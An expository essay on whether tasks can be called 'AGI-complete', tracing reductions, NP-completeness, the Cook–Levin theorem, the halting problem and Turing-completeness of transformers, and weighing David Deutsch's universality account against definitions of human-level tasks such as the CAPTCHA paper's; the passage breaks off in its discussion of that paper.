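# AGI-completeness: classifying tasks by analogy with NP-completeness and Turing-completeness

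## Reductions and completeness in computer science

AGI-completeness is a proposed property of tasks. A task is AGI-complete if humans can do it and every other task humans can do reduces to it, so that a machine able to do this one task could, with some routine translation, do all the rest. "AGI" is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with about the same breadth of ability as a human. An older name for the idea is "AI-complete", which people have applied to computer vision, language understanding, driving and the peer review of scientific papers, mostly on intuition. The word "complete" comes from the theory of computation, where completeness is an exact property of a problem and must be proved using reductions.

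### Problems, P and NP

In computer science, a problem is an infinite family of inputs, each with a correct answer. "Is 91 prime?" is a single input to the primality problem. The full problem covers every whole number, and a method solves it only if it correctly answers yes or no for all of them. The family has to be infinite because a programmer could store the answers to a finite list of questions in a table, which would leave no difficulty to study.

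The standard theoretical machine for running a method is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol; a head that reads and writes one square at a time; a finite set of internal states; and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts when it enters certain states. A Turing machine can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can, and its simplicity keeps proofs short.

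Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps a method takes grows with n, the length of the input. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that they consider a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for the reverse task, factoring an n-digit number into primes, takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, and most internet cryptography relies on that gap. Details of the machine, such as whether it has one tape or two, rarely change whether a running time is polynomial or exponential. A polynomial-time method that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time overall, and reductions depend on this.

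P is the class of yes/no problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a machine can check in polynomial time. In the definition that Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, use, a problem L belongs to NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time machine M such that, for every input x,

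x is a yes-input of L if and only if some string u of length p(|x|) makes M(x, u) = 1.

Here |x| is the length of x. The string u is the certificate, and M is the verifier.

Satisfiability and independent set are two problems in NP. The input to satisfiability is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes the formula true. That assignment is the certificate, since anyone can plug it in and check. The input to independent set is a graph (a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them) and a number k, and the question is whether the graph has k vertices with no edge between any two. Arora and Barak give the example of a dinner party, where the vertices are possible guests, an edge joins two people who are not on speaking terms, and the host wants k guests who are all on speaking terms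 with one another. The certificate is a list of k such guests.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a machine that can find the answer quickly doesn't need a certificate. Trying every possible certificate solves any problem in NP, but it takes exponential time. Aaronson gives the example of searching for a mathematical proof a thousand symbols long, where the universe would run down before a computer had checked all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. The field's main open question is whether a much faster method always exists, which would mean that P equals NP. Most researchers believe that it does not.

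NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", a name that comes from an equivalent definition. A nondeterministic Turing machine has a choice of moves at each step, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to an accepting state. That sequence serves as the certificate. The machine is purely a mathematical device.

### Reductions, hardness and completeness

A reduction is a procedure that solves one problem by using a solver for another. The strictest form, the many-one reduction, translates inputs of one problem into inputs of the other. A problem B many-one reduces to a problem C if there is a function f, computable in polynomial time, such that x is a yes-input of B exactly when f(x) is a yes-input of C. Anyone with a solver for C can then solve B by translating x, running the solver once and returning its answer unchanged. Without the time limit, f could solve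 B itself, making the solver for C unnecessary. Reducing B to C shows that C is at least as hard as B, though newcomers often get this direction backwards.

A Turing reduction is less restrictive. It may call the solver for C many times, choose each query based on earlier answers, and use the answers in any way. Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) formalised this with a "query machine", a Turing machine with an extra tape on which it writes queries to an oracle. An oracle is a hypothetical solver that answers instantly and whose inner workings are left unspecified.

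Take an oracle that only answers yes or no to the question whether a formula is satisfiable, and suppose that the aim is to find an actual satisfying assignment for

(x or y or not-z) and (not-x or y or z).

The procedure first asks the oracle whether the formula is satisfiable, and the answer is yes. Setting x = true satisfies the first bracket and leaves "y or z". The oracle again answers yes, so x stays true. Setting y = false leaves "z", and the answer is still yes, so y stays false. Setting z = false makes the formula false, so the oracle answers no and z must be true. The resulting assignment is x true, y false, z true. For a formula with n variables, Arora and Barak's version of this procedure needs at most 2n + 1 questions. A single translated question would not be enough, because one yes-or-no answer cannot convey a whole assignment.

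A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. An NP-complete problem is thus one of the hardest problems in NP. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-complete problem would prove that P equals NP, and if P equals NP, such a method exists for all of them. If B reduces to C and C reduces to D, then B also reduces to D, because applying one polynomial-time translation after another still takes polynomial time.

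Defining completeness for a class of problems does not guarantee that the class has a complete problem. For every problem in the class, there might be a harder one. Michael Sipser showed in 1982 that a class of problems solvable with the help of coin tosses and a suitable oracle has no complete problem.

### One reduction worked in full

The formula from the last example can also illustrate how satisfiability reduces to independent set. The two problems look unrelated because one is about logic and the other is about points and lines.

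Each bracket in the formula is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in a clause is a literal. The translation makes one vertex for every literal in every clause, six in total. The first clause gives a₁ (for x), a₂ (for y) and a₃ (for not-z), and the second gives b₁ (for not-x), b₂ (for y) and b₃ (for z).

The edges come from two rules:

- Join every pair of vertices within a clause. This gives two triangles: a₁a₂, a₁a₃, a₂a₃ and b₁b₂, b₁b₃, b₂b₃.
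- Join any two vertices whose literals contradict each other. This gives a₁b₁ (x against not-x) and a₃b₃ (not-z against z). The two copies of y agree, so a₂ and b₂ get no edge.

The graph has eight edges in total. To show that it has an independent set of size two exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, we need an argument in each direction.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, each clause contains at least one true literal. Picking one from each clause gives two vertices. They lie in different triangles, so no triangle edge joins them. Their literals are both true under the same assignment, so they cannot contradict each other. The two vertices therefore form an independent set of size two. With x true, y false and z true, the choice is a₁ and b₃.

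Now suppose that the graph has an independent set of size two. The vertices of a triangle are all neighbours, so the set contains at most one from each triangle. Since it has two vertices, it must contain exactly one from each. No edge joins these two vertices, so their literals do not conflict and one assignment can make both true. Variables that appear in neither literal can take any value. Each clause then has a true literal, so the formula is true.

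There are nine ways to pick one vertex from each triangle in the graph. Two of these pairs are joined by a contradiction edge, so the graph has seven independent sets of size two. The formula has six satisfying assignments out of eight. The two counts can differ because a reduction of this sort only has to preserve the yes-or-no answer. The answer stays no, for example, for the unsatisfiable formula "x and not-x", with one literal in each clause. Its graph has two vertices joined by an edge, and therefore no independent set of size two.

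A formula with m clauses of three literals gives a graph of 3m vertices, and the question becomes whether the graph has an independent set of size m. Constructing the graph requires comparing each pair of vertices once, which takes polynomial time. The translation does not involve searching for a satisfying assignment, and carrying it out does not show whether one exists. Cook used nearly the same construction in 1971, but he swapped edges and non-edges and so looked for a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Arora and Barak's textbook version has seven vertices per clause, one for each way of making the clause true.

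### The Cook–Levin theorem and Karp's reductions

So independent set is at least as hard as satisfiability. This matters beyond the two problems because satisfiability is complete for NP. Proving that requires a different approach, because the proof must reduce every problem in NP to satisfiability, including problems nobody has thought of yet. It can rely only on what membership in NP guarantees, which is that some nondeterministic machine accepts the yes-inputs in polynomial time. Cook's proof therefore translates the run of such a machine into a formula.

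Cook considered a nondeterministic machine that runs for at most T steps on an input w, where T is polynomial in the length of w. He introduced a true/false variable for each statement of the form "square s holds symbol i at step t", "the machine is in state i at step t" or "the head is on square s at step t". In T steps the head cannot get past square T, so the number of variables is polynomial. He then wrote clauses requiring that, at each step, the head is on exactly one square, each square has exactly one symbol and the machine is in exactly one state. Further clauses require that the tape starts with w on it, that every step follows from the one before according to the machine's table, and that the machine accepts at some point. An assignment satisfies all the clauses exactly when it describes an accepting run on w.

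The formula stays short because computation is local, as Arora and Barak put it. Each step reads and changes only a few symbols, so a few clauses can describe it. A truth table of the verifier's behaviour would also produce a formula, but an exponentially long one, so the reduction would fail.

Cook stated his result in terms of tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not a tautology, so using one problem to solve the other requires reversing the yes-or-no answer, which a Turing reduction allows but a many-one reduction does not. According to Johnson's *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (2012), Richard Karp introduced the distinction between the two kinds of reduction a year later, but Cook's proofs had in substance used only the stricter many-one kind. Leonid Levin, then a student in Moscow, found much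 the same results at about the same time. His two-page paper, published in 1973, listed six "universal search problems" and omitted the proofs. The theorem that satisfiability is NP-complete is now called the Cook–Levin theorem.

In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (1972) showed that a large number of classic unsolved problems of covering, packing, routing and scheduling either all have polynomial-time methods or all lack them. *P Versus NP*, his later account for general readers, describes a tree of reductions that reached 21 problems, of which Johnson counts 19 as additions to Cook's results. Because reductions chain together, Karp could add each problem with one reduction from a problem already in the tree, instead of encoding a machine each time. Some of these reductions take only a line. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause (x or y or not-z) becomes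 the inequality x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1. Converting every clause this way reduces satisfiability to integer programming, a problem that industrial planners meet in their daily work. Researchers have since added thousands more problems.

Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalled his frustration at failing to classify linear programming, primality and graph isomorphism (deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renaming). Linear programming and primality were later shown to be in P, but graph isomorphism has not been shown to be either in P or NP-complete. If P differs from NP, some problems in NP are neither, so calling a problem NP-complete means more than that it is in NP but outside P.

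### Bounded halting, the universal machine and the halting problem

Bounded halting can be proved NP-complete quickly. The problem is to decide, given a description of a nondeterministic machine M, a string x and a row of t strokes, whether M accepts x within t steps. It is in NP because M's sequence of choices serves as a certificate. It is NP-hard because, by definition, every problem B in NP has a nondeterministic machine M_B that accepts its yes-inputs, and only those, within q(n) steps, where q is a polynomial and n is the input length. Mapping x to the triple of M_B, x and q(|x|) strokes therefore reduces B to bounded halting in polynomial time.

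The proof that bounded halting is NP-complete is correct, but Arora and Barak, who give a close variant, think it offers little new insight. The definition of NP already involves a machine, an input and a time limit, and bounded halting just restates the defining question with all three as its input. Someone who doubted that an everyday problem could be as hard as everything in NP would still doubt it after reading the proof. Satisfiability, by contrast, is stated without machines or time limits, and logicians had studied it for their own reasons, so it was news that any polynomial-time check of any kind of certificate could be encoded in it. It is also simple enough to reduce to problems about graphs and inequalities, which would be painful to do directly from a problem about machines.

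In *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, Goldreich (2008) calls the mere existence of complete problems "amazing" and wants students to see it proved through bounded halting before they meet satisfiability. This is a reasonable view, since some classes have no complete problem. But bounded halting shows only that a complete problem exists. The practical importance of NP-completeness comes from satisfiability and Karp's tree of reductions.

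To check a certificate for bounded halting, one machine has to simulate the steps of another. A universal machine can do this for any machine M. It takes a description of M and an input x, as strings on its tape, and carries out what M would do on x. Goldreich notes that simulating t steps takes time polynomial in t and in the lengths of M and x. The time limit therefore has to be written in unary, as a row of t strokes. In binary, one million takes only 20 digits, and a million simulated steps would be far too many for an input that short. Goldreich shows that with a binary limit, the search form of the problem is still hard for the class but no longer belongs to it.

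Without the time limit, the problem is close to the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine M ever stops on a given input x. No machine can solve it. Suppose a machine H always output the correct yes or no. We could then build a machine D that takes the description of a machine M, runs H to find out whether M halts on its own description, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. When D runs on its own description, it stops exactly if H outputs that it does not. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such H exists.

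The halting problem is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because a complete problem must also belong to NP and the halting problem does not. Satisfiability reduces to it because, for any formula, we can write a machine that tries every assignment in turn, halts if one works and otherwise loops forever. The formula is satisfiable exactly when that machine halts. Cook compared the relation between tautologies and NP to that between the halting problem and the wider class of problems whose yes answers some machine can eventually confirm, with no limit on time. He regretted that the argument with D does not seem to carry over and settle whether P equals NP.

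Unlike these terms, "Turing-complete" describes a machine or programming language rather than a problem. It means that the machine or language can simulate any Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Universal machines and nearly all programming languages in ordinary use are Turing-complete. Proving that a system is Turing-complete involves showing how it can simulate other machines, without reference to a class of problems. The definition doesn't consider speed, so a Turing-complete system may be too slow to be practical. Nor can a system solve the halting problem by being Turing-complete, since no Turing machine can solve it.

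### What a proof of NP-completeness leaves open

NP-completeness is a statement about the worst case. The formula in the worked example belongs to an NP-complete problem, yet anyone can satisfy it in a few seconds. Many inputs that arise in practice are nearly as easy. Karp spent part of the 1970s trying to explain why simple rules of thumb do so well on them, and in 2010 he wrote that their success "remains a mystery". Typical inputs can still be hard, however. Johnson gives the example of Concorde, the leading program for finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Its median running time seems to grow exponentially in the square root of the number of cities, even when they are scattered at random over a square. He concludes that practitioners have learned to take NP-completeness seriously as a warning. Finding a nearly shortest trip can be far easier. When distances behave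 like distances on a map, a fast method by Nicos Christofides guarantees a trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

NP-completeness also describes how a problem's difficulty grows with input size, so it doesn't determine how hard the problem is at any fixed size. There are finitely many formulas with at most a hundred symbols, for example, and a big enough table could store the answers to all of them. Aaronson concedes that the distinction between polynomial and exponential time can mislead. A method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it would be faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on every input anyone will ever see. He defends the distinction because such cases have rarely come up in practice.

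Reductions show how hard problems are relative to one another, not that any of them is hard in itself. If P equals NP, every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method, and no one has proved that P and NP differ. At the 1972 conference where Karp presented his paper, John Hopcroft pointed out that, for all anyone knew, every problem in NP could be solved in linear time. He thought it reasonably safe to predict that within five years nobody would prove that even one of the complete problems needs more than quadratic time. Forty years later, Johnson reported that there was still no such proof. People believe these problems are hard because many have tried and failed to find a fast method for any of them. They were working on many different problems, but reductions connect these problems, so all the failures are evidence about the same question.

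### The origin of "AI-complete"

The name "NP-complete" came from a poll. Karp had used the term "polynomial complete", and in 1973 Donald Knuth asked his colleagues to choose between "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous". Johnson and others wrote in "NP-complete" instead, and Knuth declared it the winner in January 1974. By the 1980s the term was well known among computer scientists, and the AI researcher Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with it.

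An early printed use of the term "AI-complete" is in Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral thesis, *Daydreaming and Computation*. Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem, reasoning that if we could solve any one problem in artificial intelligence, we could solve all the others. This is a reduction claim: a solver for any one task could be used as an oracle to solve every other. Read literally, it is much stronger than any claim in Cook or Karp, because it makes every problem in the field complete, with no counterpart to graph isomorphism or to the easy problems in P.

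The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond, took up the term in March 1991 with a different emphasis. In a later edition, with text from 2003, the entry *AI-complete* applies the word to problems whose solution "presupposes" a human-level intelligence, and glosses it as "just too hard". Its examples are seeing as well as a human and understanding and speaking a language as well as a human. The entry makes a requirement claim, that anything able to do the task must have general intelligence inside it. Completeness does not imply such a requirement. A solver for satisfiability is useful for every problem in NP however it works internally, and an oracle's internal workings are not specified at all. The entry's evidence is that all attempts so far had foundered on the amount of context and "intelligence" that the problems seemed to need. A similar record of failures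 supports the belief that P differs from NP, but there reductions connect the problems that people have failed to solve.

A year after the Jargon File, Stuart Shapiro's survey article in the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992) had a section on "AI-complete tasks". It lists whole areas of research, including natural language, vision and robotics, on the grounds that solving any one of them would amount to producing a generally intelligent program. An area of research has no set of inputs or correct answers, so it is not a problem in the sense of Cook and Karp. Programs have since made great progress in several of Shapiro's areas, but this has not settled whether the label was right.

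## Choosing the model: a hardest task or a universal machine

People who call a task AGI-complete borrow from both NP-completeness, which classifies problems, and Turing-completeness, which classifies systems. If any NP-complete problem can be solved efficiently, they all can. Turing-completeness is a threshold, and all systems that reach it can compute the same functions, though some take far longer than others.

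The NP-completeness analogy classifies tasks, while the Turing-completeness analogy classifies systems. Someone who calls driving AGI-complete in the first sense has to explain how a machine that can drive could help with tax returns and poetry. To call a language model general in the second sense, one has to show that the range of tasks it can do has no serious gaps.

| | NP-completeness | Turing-completeness |
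|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | Problems | Machines, programming languages and other systems |
| The map | A polynomial-time translation from every problem in NP into the complete one | A translation from every Turing machine into a program or starting state for the system |
| What it ignores | Polynomial differences in running time, and how a solver works inside | All differences in time and memory |
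| What one may infer | A fast method for one complete problem gives a fast method for everything in NP | The system can compute whatever any Turing machine can, given enough time and memory |

The threshold exists because simulations can be chained, as reductions can. A system that can simulate one universal machine can also simulate every machine that the universal machine can, which is all of them. It also seems that no system can compute more than a universal machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure, and nobody has found a physical device that can compute more. Systems above the threshold therefore differ in speed and memory but not in which functions they can compute.

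Ignoring limits on time and memory is a large concession. Aaronson points out that nearly every problem people want to solve is computable in Turing's sense, so the question is which ones a machine can solve with a feasible amount of time and memory. He compares the gap between feasible and infeasible computations to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. A machine with a correct method for preparing tax returns still could not do an accountant's job if each return took longer than the age of the universe.

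### The halting problem as a bridge

The halting problem links the two kinds of completeness. The class of tasks here is the recognisable problems, which are yes/no problems for which some machine halts on every yes-input and runs forever on every no-input. An example is whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. A machine can try combinations of whole numbers one by one and halt when it finds a solution. If there is no solution, the machine runs forever, and someone watching it never learns that the answer is no.

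The halting problem for a universal machine U is to decide, given any machine M and input x, whether U ever halts when it simulates M on x. This problem is recognisable, because we can run U and wait for it to halt. It is also hard for the class of recognisable problems, by the same argument as for bounded halting but without the time limit. Any recognisable problem B has a machine M_B that halts on exactly B's yes-inputs, so translating each input x into the pair (M_B, x) reduces B to U's halting problem. U's halting problem is therefore complete for the class.

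The proof depends on U being universal, because if U could simulate only some machines, the translation would work only for some problems. This means that for every universal machine, predicting whether that machine will halt is a complete task. No machine can solve the halting problem, so a universal machine cannot do this task itself. A machine can therefore be universal without being able to solve a complete problem.

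We could define a similar task for human work, which is to do what a competent person would do when given any instructions. This task is complete almost by definition, just as bounded halting is for NP, and its completeness gives equally little reason to think that driving or mathematics is complete.

### Universality as an account of general intelligence

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argues that general intelligence has a threshold of the same kind. He starts from a principle that extends the Church–Turing thesis from procedures to physics. In Quanta Magazine's (2015) version, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that a finite process could realise. A brain is a physical system, so some program would reproduce whatever it does. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch concluded that AGI must be possible,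 although he thought the field had made no progress in six decades.

Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that the same principle limits how far an AGI could surpass people. He reasons that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything an AGI can, except where they lack speed or memory, and technology could give people more of both.

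One objection is that love or mathematical insight might need special hardware. Deutsch argues in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that any special part of the brain interacts with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could therefore replace that part and give the ability to a person who lacked it.

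Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create an explanation for anything that can be explained. The online essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* presents this as a consequence of the Church–Turing thesis. Deutsch guesses that AGI will arrive in a jump. He thinks a chatbot can gradually get better at imitating people without getting any closer to thinking, because universality does not come in degrees.

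Critics in online forums reply that no brain is literally a universal machine. A Turing machine has unlimited tape, whereas a brain has limited memory, and nobody can wipe it and load a new program. A device with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ internal states, so without outside help it must eventually halt or repeat itself. Deutsch's supporters answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it, using paper and computers. This extends what a person and a stack of paper can compute together, but it doesn't show that the person will understand the result. Someone with enough paper could carry out by hand a program that answers questions in Mandarin without learning any Mandarin.

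In *David Deutsch*, Patel raises a different problem, how much people differ. He cites a literacy survey that placed 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at its lowest level, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether people at that level could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch attributes the limitation to software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn, and argues that it is too common to be a matter of hardware. Patel then brings up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch thinks that such studies cannot control for every way adults might treat similar children alike.

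His most surprising answer is his guess that programming an ape's brain with a full human intellect would be possible in principle, though immoral. This is compatible with the claim that brains are universal. But if an ape's brain is universal hardware too, then universal hardware cannot explain why some people understand quantum theory and apes do not. The difference must lie in the program, which the theorems about universal machines do not identify.

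### Simple systems, transformers and prompts

Very simple systems can be Turing-complete. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. With the right starting pattern, this grid can compute anything that a Turing machine can. It still couldn't replace a human worker, because someone has to design the pattern first.

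The same holds for neural networks. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, studied the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. The transformer produces one list of numbers for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol under its head. It works out the next list as follows:

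1. One layer applies the machine's table of rules to find the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. The next layer combines all the moves so far to work out which square the head has reached.
3. A further layer finds the last time the head was on that square and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, the symbol is a blank.

Pérez and his co-authors had to idealise the network. It stores numbers with unlimited precision, and its attention mechanism, which looks back at earlier steps, picks out the best match exactly, whereas real transformers usually blend many steps. Precision matters because the network needs to keep track of positions. Without position information, its output depends only on the proportions of symbols in the input, so it gives the same answer for "ab" and "aabb" and cannot determine whether the number of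 a's is even. With fixed precision, there are only finitely many position labels, which has the same effect as a larger alphabet, and the network is not Turing-complete.

Pérez and colleagues also note that a Turing-complete network may still be unable to learn algorithms in practice. Their proof involves no learning. They set the network's parameters using the transition table of the machine they want to simulate, so whoever builds the network must already have the program.

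That construction uses a separate transformer for each machine. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead built a single transformer that can compute any computable function if its prompt contains the right program. The program is written in a small language that works on two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction moves a head one cell left or right, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit, or halts. The transformer writes out a record of each step, known as a chain of thought, and uses it to reconstruct the state of the tapes. A simple routine then extracts the answer.

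A small example shows how much the prompt has to contain. Suppose that we want to change every 0 in the input to a 1 and every 1 to a 0. Qiu and her colleagues' encoding is awkward to read at first: it stores an input digit 0 as the pair 10 and a 1 as the pair 11, and keeps 00 for blank tape. The program therefore has to flip the second cell of every pair:

1. If the cell holds 0, go to step 9.
2. Move right.
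3. If the cell holds 1, go to step 6.
4. Write 1.
5. If the cell holds 1, go to step 7.
6. Write 0.
7. Move right.
8. If the cell holds 1, go to step 2.
9. Halt.

Step 5 always jumps, skipping step 6, because step 4 has just written a 1. For the input 01, the tape starts as 1011 and ends as 1110, which stands for 10. The prompt gives the entire method, and the transformer only has to follow it.

Qiu and colleagues' method is efficient. If a Turing machine computes a function in t steps, their transformer needs at most about t log t chain-of-thought steps. The precision it needs grows only with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and t, but because it still grows, hardware with fixed precision can run the construction only up to some limit. Qiu and colleagues also rule out the transformer merely storing answers, since it is finite and there are infinitely many computable functions.

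The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but it gives no way to find one, and trying every program would take far too long. For much human work, finding the procedure is most of the job. A machine that can follow any procedure does not help a person who needs a tax return and does not know how to prepare one. Real language models often respond well to short, vague requests, but they can do this because they were trained on large amounts of data. A theorem about a hand-built network does not explain that ability or set a limit on it.

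Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued publicly about generality in December 2025. LeCun called general intelligence an illusion because people can only consider problems they can imagine, Fast Company (2025) reports. The Decoder notes that his evidence for human limits was chess, which people play poorly compared with machines. Hassabis replied that brains and AI foundation models, the large models trained on broad data, are "approximate Turing Machines". In theory, he wrote, such systems can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

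Both can be right. Given unlimited time and paper, a person could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, but LeCun's example concerns how well people play under ordinary limits, which Turing-completeness ignores.

Hassabis himself does not think Turing-machine generality is enough for AGI, and his forecasts concern abilities that a proof of Turing-completeness does not measure. In January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). In February he said they lacked learning after deployment, coherent long-term planning and, above all, consistency. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reports his example of models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still slip on elementary problems when someone words them differently. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026)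 reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years.

### Who finds the program

Deutsch would agree that a Turing-complete system need not be intelligent. He argues that a general intelligence finds its own programs and chooses what to use them for. In his example, an AGI playing chess could learn to win, but it could also refuse to play, aim for an interesting position instead of a winning one, or invent a new game. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him contrasting human thought with the mechanical translation of "prompts into output", which is what Qiu's transformer does.

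The difference between universality and what Deutsch wants comes down to the order of two phrases:

- **Turing-completeness:** for every computable task, there is a program that makes the system do it.
- **General intelligence:** there is one program that, for every task a human can do, makes the system do it from the kind of description a human would get.

The first statement allows a different program for each task, so someone who understands the task can write a new one each time, while the second requires a single program to handle every task. If the description could be a full set of machine instructions, any universal machine would meet the second condition too, and the two statements would hardly differ. Deutsch's reply therefore adds the ability to work from much less than full instructions. He also requires the system to choose its own goals, which is a further condition because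 a machine could be excellent at working out how to do assigned tasks without ever choosing one.

If a computer can simulate a brain, then a program with these abilities exists. But this is another existence result, and it doesn't make the program any easier to find.

It is also unclear whether the ability to find programs has a sharp threshold. For computation, the threshold follows from a proof that any machine able to simulate one universal machine can simulate them all. Nobody has proved that a system able to explain some things can explain everything else. Deutsch relies on human evolution, in which he thinks people's various abilities arrived together. He acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed, and blames cultures that suppressed new ideas. But a gradual improvement in the ability to explain things could also have produced a long period with little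 progress, so this history is weak evidence for a jump. The unevenness of current models doesn't settle the question either, since it could mean that they are still below the threshold or that there is none.

Deutsch's account is also a poor basis for calling any particular task AGI-complete. He holds that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion for a successful output, and he illustrates how odd a test would be with an imagined school exam in disobedience that gives extra credit to pupils who don't turn up. If he is right, an AGI might refuse any task an examiner set, and a narrow program might pass. He distinguishes between kinds of system but does not rank tasks. A classification of tasks has to start from NP-completeness, which uses reductions and takes account of computing resources.

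### The reduction, requirement and timing claims

Even when people apply "AGI-complete" to tasks, they can mean different things by it. The reduction claim, found in Mueller's thesis, is that a solver for one task could be made to do all the others. The requirement claim, found in the Jargon File, is that only something with general intelligence could do the task. The timing claim is a forecast that nobody will automate the task before building general intelligence.

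Each claim needs its own evidence. The reduction claim needs a description of how to turn other tasks into questions for the solver, and the requirement claim needs an argument that rules out every narrow way of doing the task. The timing claim depends on research, money and demand as well as on difficulty. Two problems can both be very hard without a solution to one helping with the other. So the common informal argument that a task must be the same problem as AGI because both are very hard gives some support to the timing claim but hardly any to the reduction claim.

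A task could require general intelligence without every other task reducing to it. Suppose only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at grandmaster level. Playing chess would still produce only moves. A standard board has finitely many positions, and there is no general way to turn a legal dispute or a leaking pipe into one of them. In fact, grandmaster-level chess turned out not to require general intelligence. Deutsch observes that chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 by restricting their search ever more tightly to promising moves.

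The reduction claim can hold while the requirement claim fails. Suppose the task is to carry out any written instruction that a competent person could complete in an hour at a keyboard, and assume that all other human work can be broken down into such instructions. A gigantic table with a good response to every possible instruction up to some length could then serve as an oracle for everything else, yet it would contain only stored text and no general intelligence. No one could build a table that large, so a defender of the requirement claim might limit the claim to machines that fit inside the universe. That is reasonable, but the claim then depends on the resources that different designs need, and the reduction gives no information about those.

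The timing claim can be true for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. Suppose a volunteer sorts a museum's button collection by size and colour. A company could build a robot to do this, but no one would pay for it, so the first machine to do the job may well be a general-purpose one. Sorting buttons would still not require general intelligence, and a button sorter would be useless for other work.

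The reduction claim also does not imply the timing claim. Even if a solver for one task could be turned into a machine for all the others, engineers might spend years working out how to do this, and they would have automated the first task before they had general intelligence. Similarly, someone could find a fast method for satisfiability before anyone had written the programs that apply it to scheduling or routing.

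The requirement claim implies the timing claim if "general intelligence" means the same thing in both. If every machine that does the task has general intelligence, no one can automate the task before general intelligence exists. But people often use different standards. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges had to tell machines from people. The judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. She also reports that four scholars at UC San Diego consider current language models to be AGI by reasonable standards. Someone who shares their standard could hold that passing this test requires general intelligence, but by Hassabis's stricter standard, a machine passed it while AGI was still years away.

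## Stating the tasks and fixing the human standard

The reduction claim is about every task that humans can do. Testing it requires a definition of those tasks, just as Cook needed a definition of NP before he could prove a problem complete for it. The definition has to specify what form a task takes and whose abilities determine which tasks belong to the class. Four papers published between 2003 and 2012 specified these differently, so a task can belong to the class under one definition but not another.

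### Instances, a distribution and an answer function

The earliest of the four papers, *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), came from computer security. A CAPTCHA is a test that a program can generate and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Yahoo! used one to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts by requiring applicants to type a distorted word shown on the screen. To pin down what makes such a test hard for programs, the paper defines an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f is a function that gives the right answer to each instance. Some fraction α > 0 of humans must also answer correctly with probability above δ when the instances come from D.

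A program solves the problem at accuracy δ within time τ if it never takes longer than τ on any instance and is right with probability at least δ on an instance drawn from D.

Here is how the definition applies to distorted words, using invented numbers. Suppose that a computer makes each image by choosing one of 500 words, one of four fonts and one of a million distortions. S then contains two billion images. Under D, the word "house" comes up 10 per cent of the time, the other 499 words share the rest equally, and all fonts and distortions are equally likely. The function f returns the word in an image. Let δ be 0.9 and τ be one second. If 700 of 1,000 volunteers read more than 90 per cent of the images correctly, α is about 0.7, and the human condition is easily met.

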